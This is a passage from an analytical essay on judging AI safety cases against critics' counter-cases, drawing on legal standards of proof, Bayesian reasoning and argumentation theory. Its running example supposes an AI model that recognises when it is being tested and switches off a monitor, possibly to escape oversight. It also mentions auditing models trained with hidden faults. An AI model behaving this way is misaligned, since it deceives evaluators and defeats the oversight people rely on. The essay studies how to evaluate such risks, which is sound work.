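If the benefit B is 1 and the loss L is 10,000, deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,001, or just under 0.01%. The example's threshold of 0.1% corresponds to a loss about 1,000 times the benefit, so it would be about ten times too lenient in this case.

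In 1968, the legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse, the threshold is 91%, close to the judges' average for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

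High stakes alone don't justify a stricter standard, as Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof*. If we multiply both B and L by 100, the threshold stays the same. So a critic needs to argue that the possible loss is large compared with the benefit. Saying that AI is a high-stakes technology isn't enough, because a developer can say this too, citing diseases that the model might help cure. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should be surer of an applicant who wants to carry hazardous substances than of one who wants to drive an ordinary car.

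Kaplow mainly objects that conventional standards don't account for how people respond to them. Someone who might be punished by mistake may avoid good activities, and someone who expects to escape punishment may do more harm. The best standard for punishing past conduct therefore depends on how much harm it deters and how much good it discourages, which may have little to do with whether a particular defendant is probably guilty.

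Licences and drug approvals are closer to the simple formula, because the decision is about what to permit next. But they also affect what companies do beforehand. A drug company decides which research to pay for partly by guessing what the regulator will accept. A strict standard for AI might lead developers to build models whose safety is easier to demonstrate, or to abandon useful models that would have been safe. A lenient one might lead them to submit riskier models that they would otherwise have held back. Kaplow concedes that the data needed to measure such effects are hard to get. These effects seem like a good reason to adjust a threshold after some experience with it, but they don't help a regulator choose where to set it at first.

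### When the safety case may be wrong

A developer's estimate of the risk normally assumes that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop this assumption. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

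Serious flaws are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also describe the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people worried that the collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but it relied on around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

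The report did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out. After correcting for it, they estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

Now apply the formula to the AI example. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if the safety case is sound and 1% if it is flawed. At first, the decision-maker thinks there is a 5% chance of a flaw. The total risk is

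0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%,

which is below the 0.1% threshold. Then the critic shows that the model can probably recognise when someone is testing it, and the decision-maker raises the chance of a flaw to 20%. The total becomes

0.80 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 1% ≈ 0.21%,

which is above the threshold. The critic has not shown that the model is unsafe, and the decision-maker still thinks the safety case is probably sound. The model fails anyway, because a 20% chance of being wrong about it is too high.

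The verdict changes when the chance of a flaw reaches about 9%, so the decision-maker must be at least 91% sure that the safety case is sound. The decision-maker can calculate this standard of proof from the risk threshold and how dangerous the model would be if the safety case were flawed, rather than choosing it arbitrarily. The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.1% and a risk of 0.01% if the safety case is sound.

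| Risk of catastrophe if the safety case is flawed | How sure the decision-maker must be that it is sound |
|---|---|
| 0.1% or less | No minimum |
| 0.2% | 53% |
| 0.4% | 77% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |

The middle three rows roughly match the judges' averages for the three legal standards. A preponderance of the evidence might be enough for a model that would be only slightly too risky if its developer were wrong, but a model that could be very dangerous needs more certainty than a criminal conviction does.

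The developer can respond to the critic by repairing the argument, which lowers the chance of a flaw. It can also add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for doing this. The analysis gave three arguments. The first was that any black holes the machine produced would evaporate. The second was that black holes that somehow didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. The third was that the survival of dense stars rules out dangerous black holes even if both earlier arguments fail. An AI developer might show that limits on the model's access would keep the risk to 0.2% even if the test results are worthless. With a 20% chance that the main argument is flawed, the total risk would then be about 0.05%, and the model would pass.

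### Are the numbers any good?

The obvious objection is that these numbers are guesses. Ord and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that the chance of a flaw in the Large Hadron Collider's safety report was as low as one in 10,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests one in ten or one in 100. Nobody knows how to settle a disagreement that large, and the chance of disaster if a report is flawed is even harder to estimate.

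Researchers have proposed many methods for calculating confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that the inventors of a method usually gave an example where it produced a plausible answer, but didn't test whether it worked in practice. They showed that the methods could also produce implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should recommend the methods for deciding whether to field a critical system until they have been validated.

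Barrett and colleagues found a different problem when they tried two such methods on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could be that sure about claims that involve predicting the future, and a full safety case has many more components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Separate arguments for the same claim would make the target easier to reach. They also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, so that outsiders could reproduce the results. This may help with transparency, but the estimates could still be poor.

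Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics*, the classic legal critique of quantification, concludes that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials and that these methods conflict with other important values. Some of those values, such as respect for the accused, have no obvious counterpart in a decision about an AI model. But the worry that a precise-looking number will crowd out better evidence also applies to that decision.

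However, studies of mock jurors reviewed in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* found that stricter standards made verdicts for the plaintiff rarer, as intended, when researchers defined the standards with percentages, but not when they defined them only in words.

Some guesses are much better than others. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers told the commission investigating the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' guess was pretty close. Price argues that we can't avoid rough expert estimates when we have to choose anyway and doing nothing is one of the choices.

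A sensible compromise is to use the numbers to find out which disagreements matter. In the example, the model passes whether the chance of a flaw is 3% or 6%, so there is no point arguing about which is right. But it matters a lot whether the chance is above or below 9%. If reasonable experts disagree about that, the calculation can't settle the decision, but it can be used to choose what the next tests should investigate.

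#### Losses so large that they swamp everything

As L grows, the threshold B ÷ (B + L) shrinks towards zero. A critic with even a far-fetched story about how a model might cause human extinction could therefore demand a threshold that no safety case could meet. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging".

Price accepts that the worse the outcome, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. As a very rough upper limit for AI that threatens the whole species, he suggests one in 10 million, about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. He doesn't specify whether the equivalent of a flight is a model, a deployment or a year, and the choice greatly affects how strict the limit is. He answers the mugging objection by relying on the expertise of those raising the concern, and adds that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. *Epistemics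 (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to a common way of producing such probabilities, in which someone assigns a dramatic claim a 1% chance without substantial new evidence and then relies on the size of the stakes to justify taking it seriously.

That objection seems right about bare assertions, but it is weaker against a critic who can describe how the disaster would happen and produce some evidence for the steps. Ord and colleagues make a related point. We can't completely rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A counter-case should have to explain why deploying the system is more likely to cause the disaster than refusing to deploy it.

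A decision-maker can also limit the problem by setting thresholds for different levels of harm before reviewing any particular model. Clymer and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for worse outcomes and cite a table from aviation that combines five levels of likelihood with five of severity. Choosing the thresholds still requires a judgement about values, but neither side can then move them during the argument by imagining a worse catastrophe or a greater benefit.

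#### The same probability on more or less evidence

Suppose a decision-maker estimates the same 0.06% risk of catastrophe for two models, one after a week of tests and the other after years of closely monitored use. The formulas give the same result for both, but most people would be more comfortable with the second model. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes described this as a difference in the "weight" of the evidence, which increases with any new evidence, whether the probability rises or falls.

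In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Nobody has a ticket to prove they paid, and the organisers sue one spectator at random. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, enough for a preponderance of the evidence, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win when they have no evidence about this spectator in particular. Cohen concluded that legal proof depends on how many ways of being wrong the evidence has eliminated, not on ordinary probability. A developer would be making much the same argument as the organisers if it argued that its model must be safe because almost no earlier models had caused disasters.

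You can think that weight matters without accepting Cohen's whole theory. When there is little evidence, new evidence is likely to change the estimate, so waiting is more valuable. In the AI example, a 5% chance of a flaw gave a total risk of about 0.06%. If another month of tests would reliably reveal whether the safety case was flawed, the decision-maker could approve the model only if the case was sound, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to about 0.01%. So a model can pass the threshold today and still be worth delaying, if the reduction in risk outweighs the drawbacks of waiting. For the model with years of monitored use, another month would probably reveal very little.

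### What "low" and "very low" hide

Many assessments describe risk in words rather than numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "low" and "very low" in its reviews. Readers often take such words to mean something the writer didn't intend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but members of the public took the phrase to mean between 65% and 75% in a survey described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*.

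The problem is worse for rare catastrophes, because everyday words hardly distinguish between small probabilities. Most people would call both 0.06% and 0.21% "very low", but in the AI example the developer wins at 0.06% and loses at 0.21%. Two reviewers could agree that the risk is very low without noticing that they disagree about whether to deploy the model.

A verbal grade can also leave it unclear

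- what outcome it refers to, since a low risk of a data breach is very different from a low risk of mass deaths;
- whether it covers a month, six months or the model's whole lifetime;
- whether it allows for the possibility that the safety case is flawed;
- how much evidence the reviewer had.

A single percentage can also leave out most of these things. In the climate survey, readers understood best when they saw words and numbers together. For an AI model, a reviewer might write that the risk of catastrophe over six months is "very low (about 0.06%)", based on a 0.01% risk if the safety case is sound, a 1% risk if it is not, and a 5% chance that it is not. A critic can then say which of those numbers is wrong, and why.

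## Comparing the two arguments point by point

Even with a standard of proof, the decision-maker has to reach a verdict from two documents that may contain hundreds of claims between them. Logicians, legal theorists and safety engineers have developed methods for this. The simplest is based only on which arguments conflict. Others also account for how strong the arguments are, how well the evidence separates safe systems from unsafe ones, or how many objections remain.

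### Which arguments survive

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) reduces a dispute to a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, leaving out their content and strength. Researchers still use Dung's definitions, for example in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026).

Take three arguments about the AI model from earlier sections:

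- S, from the developer: the model passed its safety tests, so it is safe enough to deploy.
- A, from the critic: the model can tell when someone is testing it, so its test results are weak evidence about deployment.
- R, the developer's reply: the model also passed tests disguised as ordinary use, so its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test.

A attacks S, and R attacks A. If the critic has no answer to R, nothing attacks R. Dung's cautious rule starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, which here is only R. It then adds any argument if the accepted arguments attack all of its attackers, so it adds S because R attacks A. Another round adds nothing, so the procedure stops with R and S accepted. Dung calls this set the "grounded extension".

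Now suppose the critic replies that the model may have recognised the disguised tests too. A and R then attack each other. The cautious rule starts from arguments that have no attacker, and here there are none, so it accepts nothing and S remains undecided.

Dung also has a bolder rule, which accepts a set of arguments if no member attacks another and every argument that attacks a member is attacked in return by the set. A set that meets both conditions and cannot be enlarged without breaking one of them is a "preferred extension". Here there are two, and each is a consistent reading of the dispute. The critic is right on the one containing only A, and the developer is right on the one containing R and S. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican.

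*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) distinguishes "sceptical" acceptance, where an argument must belong to every extension, from "credulous" acceptance, where one extension is enough. The safety argument passes only the credulous test, so the developer wins the deadlock only under that test. Choosing between the tests therefore amounts to assigning the burden of persuasion, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either one.

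The bigger weakness is that all attacks count equally. Suppose the critic complains that the developer didn't analyse many copies of the model working together, and the developer never replies. If we enter this as an attack on S, S drops out of every extension, however small the problem is. To fix this, some researchers rank the arguments by strength. If the decision-maker thinks R is much stronger than A, we can delete A's attack on R, and S survives A again. But the decision-maker has to judge the arguments' strength separately, because it can't be worked out from the diagram.

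I still expect the diagram to be worth drawing, because it shows where more work could change the result. More tests of the original kind would not help resolve the conflict between A and R, and the complaint about copies needs an answer whichever of the two prevails.

### A standard of proof for each claim

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) builds burdens and standards of proof into the comparison. Every claim has a standard of proof that it either meets or doesn't, so the model never returns "undecided".

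It also sorts the premises of an argument by who has to support them. In the developer's argument from test results, they might be:

- The model passed the tests. This is an ordinary premise, and the developer must support it from the start.
- The test logs are accurate. This is an assumption, which holds until someone questions it. The developer must then support it.
- The model recognised the tests. This is an exception, which counts only if the critic brings some evidence for it.

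Which side should have to produce evidence is a policy choice. Gordon and colleagues generally favour placing this burden on the side with better access to the evidence. They also note that it is easier to show one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove there were none.

*Proof Burdens and Standards* (Gordon and Walton, 2009) presents a later version in which the audience, meaning whoever judges the dispute, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. Gordon and Walton then define the legal standards by comparing the strongest argument on each side. They restate this version in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens*.

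Suppose the disputed claim is that the model could not recognise the disguised tests. The developer's best argument is that human reviewers couldn't tell the disguised tests from real conversations, and the decision-maker gives it a weight of 0.7. The critic's best argument is that the model mentioned being in a test in a few of its reasoning traces, and the decision-maker gives it 0.5. Gordon and Walton leave the thresholds to the rules of each proceeding, so the table uses invented ones.

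| Standard | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | The argument for the claim outweighs the one against | Passes, 0.7 to 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Also, the argument for the claim exceeds 0.6 and leads by more than 0.3 | Fails, because the lead is only 0.2 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Also, the argument against is below 0.2 | Fails |

The verdict depends on the standard, so it helps to fix the standard before anyone assigns weights.

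Because only the strongest argument on each side counts, a developer can't win by offering many weak ones. Gordon and Walton don't add weights together because arguments are rarely independent. In an example they borrow from Prakken, two witnesses make the same statement. Their agreement normally makes the statement more credible, but it makes it less credible if they come from a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when a statement is false. The drawback is that ten good, independent pieces of evidence count for no more than the best of them until someone combines them into a single argument and the audience gives that argument its own weight.

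Carneades breaks the deadlock between A and R by applying the burden of persuasion. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a murder case in which one witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another that the defendant had time to run away. If the testimonies are equally strong, the self-defence claim succeeds in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must disprove it, but fails in a civil trial, where the defendant must prove it. Similarly, if the arguments over whether the model recognised the disguised tests are equally strong, the side with the burden of persuasion loses that point.

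This approach can be dangerous because once a claim fails to meet its standard of proof, any argument that needs it as a premise fails too. Some logicians object that an argument with a contested premise should keep some force, as a "zombie" that is not fully dead. Gordon and colleagues reply that ignoring such an argument is not odd, because the side with the burden of proof had a chance to establish the premise and failed.

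That reply suits a trial better than a decision about safety. If the critic must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the model recognised the disguised tests, and the decision-maker ends up thinking this 40% likely, the objection is disregarded under Carneades. Yet in the earlier calculation, a 20% chance of a flaw in the safety case pushed the risk of catastrophe over the threshold. A decision-maker who uses Carneades should therefore give the critic only the burden of production on a point like this, and leave the burden of persuasion with the developer.

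### How well the evidence discriminates

Barrett and colleagues point out that a claim can look well supported after the evidence is in simply because the reader already believed it. A trusted developer could therefore benefit without producing any useful evidence. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. People often find these two probabilities easier to estimate than the probability of the claim itself.

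Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 favours the developer, a ratio below 1 favours the critic, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to measure the weight of evidence. The weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added together, with evidence for the critic counting as negative. The Kemeny and Oppenheim score from the first section contains the same information, because it equals (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1), where r is the ratio.

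The table applies this to the example, with invented probabilities. "Safe" means that the risk of catastrophe is below the threshold.

| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny and Oppenheim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes the original tests, which it can probably recognise | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| The model passes the disguised tests | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.41 |
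| The model switches off a monitor in one test | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −0.60 |

If the three items are independent, the combined ratio is about 0.63, which slightly favours the critic. A decision-maker who was 80% confident that the model was safe (odds of 4 to 1) should now be about 71% confident.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that trying a range of numbers can be enlightening. If an unsafe model would pass the disguised tests only 10% of the time instead of 40%, the combined ratio rises to 2.5 and the decision-maker's confidence to 91%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how good an unsafe model would be at spotting a disguised test, which the two sides could investigate.

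#### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer if the evidence overlaps, and the evidence in a safety case and a counter-case overlaps a lot because both draw on the same tests. The developer might cite a log of 10,000 tests to show that the model almost never breaks rules, while the critic cites the one entry where it switched off a monitor. The decision-maker should treat the whole log as one piece of evidence and compare how likely it would be if the model were safe with how likely it would be if the model were unsafe.

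*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example of mixed evidence. A college student, Tim, wants to drive a teenager, Jon, to a football game, and someone writes an assurance case to convince Jon's father that Tim is a safe driver. Suppose one of the testimonials praises Tim's driving but also mentions a minor accident that never reached the official records. The testimonial supports the claim that Tim drives well and contradicts the claim that he has never had an accident, so a reader who files it only under the first claim will miss the contradiction.

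Repeated tests cause a similar problem. If the model also passes a second set of disguised tests, treating the two sets as independent gives a ratio of 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.6. But an unsafe model that detected the first set as tests would probably detect the second. If, after passing the first set, an unsafe model would pass the second 95% of the time and a safe model 99% of the time, the second set has a ratio of only 1.04, and the two sets together have a ratio of about 2.5. Barrett and colleagues describe the general principle that further evidence adds weight to the extent that it is surprising given what we already have. A different kind of evidence, such as a study of the model's internal workings, might therefore add more weight than a much larger set of tests.

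An undercutting objection can also be counted twice. The first row of the table already includes the critic's point that the model recognises tests, which raises an unsafe model's chance of passing to 90%. Entering the point again as separate evidence that the model is unsafe would penalise the developer twice for the same weakness.

### Counting answered objections

A much simpler method is to count defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed writing confidence as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x is the number resolved. A safety case with 17 of 20 objections resolved scores 17|20. They call this a "Baconian probability", in the same tradition as Cohen's view that proof depends on eliminating ways of being wrong.

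A score of 17|20 doesn't mean 85% confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) explain in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that the theory holds that confidence rises as people raise and resolve doubts, but doesn't define by how much.

The score also doesn't distinguish between objections. Suppose the three that remain are an out-of-date reference, a missing signature and an unclear diagram. The developer could fix these in an afternoon. But the three could instead be that the model may recognise tests, that nobody has analysed many copies working together, and that nobody can explain the disabled monitor. The score is 17/20 in both cases, but the decision-maker should be close to approval only in the first.

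The count is also easy to inflate. A developer could add 80 trivial doubts, answer them all and report 97|100. This can also happen unintentionally, since engineers can often reword a claim as a defeater or a defeater as a claim. A perfect score of 2|2 may only mean that nobody looked very hard for doubts.

Experts disagree about whether answering an objection should increase confidence in an argument. One view, which Dung's framework follows, is that a successful answer only restores the argument to the status it would have had if nobody had raised the objection. The other view is that finding and resolving a doubt should increase confidence somewhat. Likelihood ratios suggest a compromise, in which an answer increases confidence if it would have been hard to give for an unsafe system. Passing a test that an unsafe model would probably fail would therefore increase confidence, but correcting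 a typing error would not.

Length can mislead in much the same way. Extra pages strengthen a safety case if they contain a separate argument for the same conclusion, but not if they only add steps that the conclusion depends on. The same goes for the critic. A story about catastrophe with ten necessary steps, each 80% likely, is only about 11% likely as a whole, even if every step sounds plausible. (For a catastrophe, of course, 11% may be far too much.)

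### What neither document contains

The argument that Tim is a safe driver covers his skill and record but not the condition of his car. If the opposing argument also covers only his driving, comparing the two won't reveal that his brakes might be worn out.

In the AI example, both sides might discuss misuse, disobedience and groups of copies but overlook that someone could steal the model's weights and run it without monitoring. Dung's diagram would have no node for theft, Carneades would have no claim to attach a standard to, and the defeater count would be no lower. The likelihood ratios would not help either, because passing a behaviour test is about as likely whether or not the weights are easy to steal.

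Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, commissioned by the British defence laboratory Dstl. They name untreated hazards as one source of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case to find such doubts. A counter-case should help, but a critic who starts from the developer's document may miss the same hazards the developer missed. Murugesan and colleagues are developing software that translates an assurance case into logical rules and searches for contradictions and gaps. Such software could flag the missing car if someone had written a rule that a driving case must cover the vehicle, but it is less likely to help with a hazard that nobody has thought of.

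The decision-maker needs a list of hazards from outside both documents. Incident reports and standards are obvious sources. Another easy method is to ask a few experts how the system could cause a catastrophe before they read either argument, then check whether both documents cover their answers.

### How reviewers actually reach confidence

People who assess safety cases for a living mostly don't use the formal methods. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance, from industries including cars, aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power.

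| Method or opinion | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had used independent or peer review | 19 |
| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had examined each reasoning step systematically | 5 |
| Had used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of quantitative methods | 13 |

Some thought that a number with no basis was worse than no number, because managers might trust it. Others asked what a score of 0.82 would mean, and whether raising it to 0.87 would be enough to deploy. The workload is another obstacle. A large industrial safety case can have about 500 nodes. One method requires four numbers for each node at the bottom of the tree and three for each node above, so an analyst would have to supply well over a thousand numbers.

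Only one practitioner clearly favoured quantitative methods. This person found it useful to give experts a provisional estimate, even an arbitrary one, and let them react to it. The same person's organisation had written a safety case for each release of a product. When it first searched systematically for doubts (defeaters), it found about 25 problems that it had missed before, and about a dozen were hard to fix.

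That is encouraging for anyone who wants critics to write counter-cases, but it is one person's recollection of one organisation. Practitioners who used defeaters also complained of having no rule for when to stop looking for more. Everyone used review, but one practitioner worried that the profession relied on it too heavily.

The study is a limited guide to choosing between opposed arguments. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and can't say how typical the sample is. They asked open questions, so some people may have forgotten to mention methods they had used. Most participants had written or reviewed safety cases, but only five had been approvers, and only six described using assessments of confidence to support a decision to deploy. The interviews also can't show whether the methods people trust lead to fewer accidents.

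Even so, the popularity of review suggests how a decision-maker might use the formal methods. A panel could discuss both documents with their authors and keep a shared record of each disputed claim, the best argument on each side, the evidence the two sides share and the standard that applies. It could use likelihood ratios only for the few claims where a different estimate would change the verdict. It could also give the decision-maker the three open objections in full, and explain what would happen if each turned out to be right, instead of giving a score like 17|20.

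## What to do with points that neither side settles

After comparing the two arguments, the decision-maker will usually have a short list of points that the developer hasn't answered and the critic hasn't proved. In the running example, four are still open:

- whether the model recognised the disguised tests;
- what many copies of it might do together;
- why it switched off a monitor;
- whether a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is acceptable at all.

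What to do about each one depends largely on why the two sides couldn't settle it.

### Why a point stays open

| Cause | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Nobody has studied many copies of the model working together | A study |
| Disputed method | The critic doubts that disguised tests can reveal how the model behaves in ordinary use | Trying the method on models with known faults |
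| Disputed interpretation | Both sides accept that the model switched off a monitor, but the developer blames a misread instruction and the critic suspects an attempt to escape oversight | A new test in which the two explanations predict different behaviour |
| Differing values | The critic thinks 0.1% is too high for any commercial product | No measurement; someone with the authority to set the threshold has to choose |

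Disputes about method can be hard to settle even with a good experiment. Anthropic has trained models to have hidden faults to test whether its auditors would find them, and the auditors did. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the result is weak evidence about whether the auditors would catch subtle or rare ones.

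A dispute about values can look like one about facts, because asking for more evidence sounds more reasonable than admitting that no evidence would be enough. The decision-maker can check by asking each side which result would change its mind. If the critic can't name one, or the developer would deploy the model whatever the tests showed, more tests won't change that side's mind. In a related request, METR asked Anthropic to specify which pieces of evidence were so important that a different result would have changed its conclusion.

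### Deciding the point against one side

The quickest option is to apply the burden of persuasion, which normally means that the developer loses every open point.

This rule is fair when the developer could have settled the point but didn't. A developer can easily study many copies of its own model, for example. The rule makes less sense when nobody knows how to settle the point, because it then amounts to a ban on the technology.

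The developer can also lose a point without losing the case, for example by giving up the claim that groups of copies are safe and promising not to run copies together. The method doesn't work for value judgments. Nobody can prove that a 0.1% risk is acceptable, so it makes little sense to say that the developer failed to prove it.

### Putting a probability on the doubt

The decision-maker can estimate how likely each unresolved doubt is to be right and add it to the total risk, instead of declaring a winner on each point. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby examine confidence from three angles: the positive argument, the defeaters that people have raised and answered, and the "residual doubts" that nobody can remove because the world is uncertain. They insist that someone consciously decide to accept each residual doubt and record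 that decision in the safety case.

Barrett and colleagues adapted the method to frontier AI, using an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They want the decision-maker to receive the main remaining doubts as well as an overall level of confidence. Car makers and aircraft software companies have standards that indicate how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but AI developers have none and must decide for themselves when to stop. To help with this, Barrett and colleagues propose ranking doubts by

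- how much the doubt could reduce confidence in the top claim;
- whether it could break the logic of the argument;
- how likely it is to be right;
- how much work it would take to resolve.

A doubt clearly comes first if it is probably right, would invalidate the safety case and takes a week to investigate. The ranking is less helpful when a doubt would also invalidate the case but is unlikely to be right and takes a year to investigate.

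#### Twenty small doubts

A long list of small doubts can matter more than any of them seems to. Suppose the safety case has 20 residual doubts, and each has a 1% chance of being fatal, meaning that the argument fails if the doubt is right. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one is fatal is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

In the running example, the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if the safety case is sound and 1% if it is flawed. An 18% chance of a flaw makes the total about 0.19%, nearly twice the threshold. The model would pass with nine such doubts and fail with ten. A decision-maker who dismissed each doubt as negligible would approve a model that should fail.

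Doubts are often not independent. One method that Barrett and colleagues tried, the "sum of doubts", adds up their probabilities. Here the sum is 20%, so the chance of a fatal flaw is at most 20%, however the doubts are related. If all 20 doubts were versions of one worry, such as that the model recognises tests, the chance could be as low as 1%. So it is worth finding out which doubts have a common cause before refining the individual estimates.

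The result still depends on the estimate for each doubt. If each had a 0.1% chance of being fatal instead of 1%, the total would be only 2% and the model would pass comfortably, but few experts could justify choosing one of those estimates over the other.

### Ordering a test

When the verdict depends on a number that nobody can defend, it is often better to gather more evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the safety case is flawed, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.21%. The decision-maker can order a test that would catch a flaw 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none.

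The probability that the case is flawed and passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability that it is sound and passes is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. So the case has a 74% chance of passing, and if it passes, the chance that it is flawed is 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 2.7%.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 74% | 2.7% | 0.04% |
| Fail | 26% | 69% | 0.70% |

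Passing the test would put the model well below the 0.1% threshold. Without the test, a decision-maker who keeps to the threshold has to refuse, so the test benefits the developer despite the delay.

For this decision, a test is worth ordering only if its result could change the outcome. With the same rate of false alarms, the test has to catch at least 64% of flaws for a pass to bring the risk under the threshold. If it caught only half, the risk after a pass would still be 0.13%, and the decision-maker would refuse whatever the result, though the test may still be useful to researchers.

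After a failed test, the developer will probably argue that it was a false alarm, and in this example 31% of failures would be. But letting the developer repeat the test until the model passes would make it unreliable. If the attempts are independent, a flawed case has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. The decision-maker should set the number of attempts beforehand and count all the results.

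### Attaching a condition

Placing a condition on the system's use is a suitable response to an unsettled point when limiting use would remove the danger, or when trouble would show early enough for someone to act. The decision-maker might ban groups of copies of the model, and might also require a second monitor that the model cannot reach. These conditions make the decision depend less on the unsettled point, though they don't resolve it.

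A condition is of little use unless it specifies who checks it, what they look for and what happens if they find it. "The developer will monitor the model closely" is too vague. A more useful condition would be "An outside auditor reads the monitoring logs each week, and the developer suspends access within 24 hours if the auditor finds that another monitor was disabled."

Critics of conditional approval reasonably worry that it becomes a way of never refusing anything. A refusal upsets somebody immediately, while a condition gives both sides something, and whoever has to enforce it later will face customers who depend on the product. In 2011, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the manufacturer run a further trial. The results, reported in 2019, showed no benefit, but the agency didn't withdraw the approval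 until 2023.

A developer can also weaken a condition before anyone has to enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A condition that the developer can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient shouldn't count for much in a decision to approve, even though Amodei may be right that rigid promises quickly become outdated in this field.

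Conditions are still worth using, because without them decision-makers would often have to refuse useful systems over doubts that a simple limit could handle. But they can be made harder to abuse. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the follow-up trial be under way before it grants this kind of approval. An AI regulator could similarly require the auditor to be in place before release, and could refuse to renew an expiring approval unless the developer shows that it has met the conditions.

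Some doubts require refusing approval because no condition attached to it could address them, for example when the developer plans to publish the model's weights or when the first sign of trouble would be the catastrophe itself.

### Recording a dissent and going ahead

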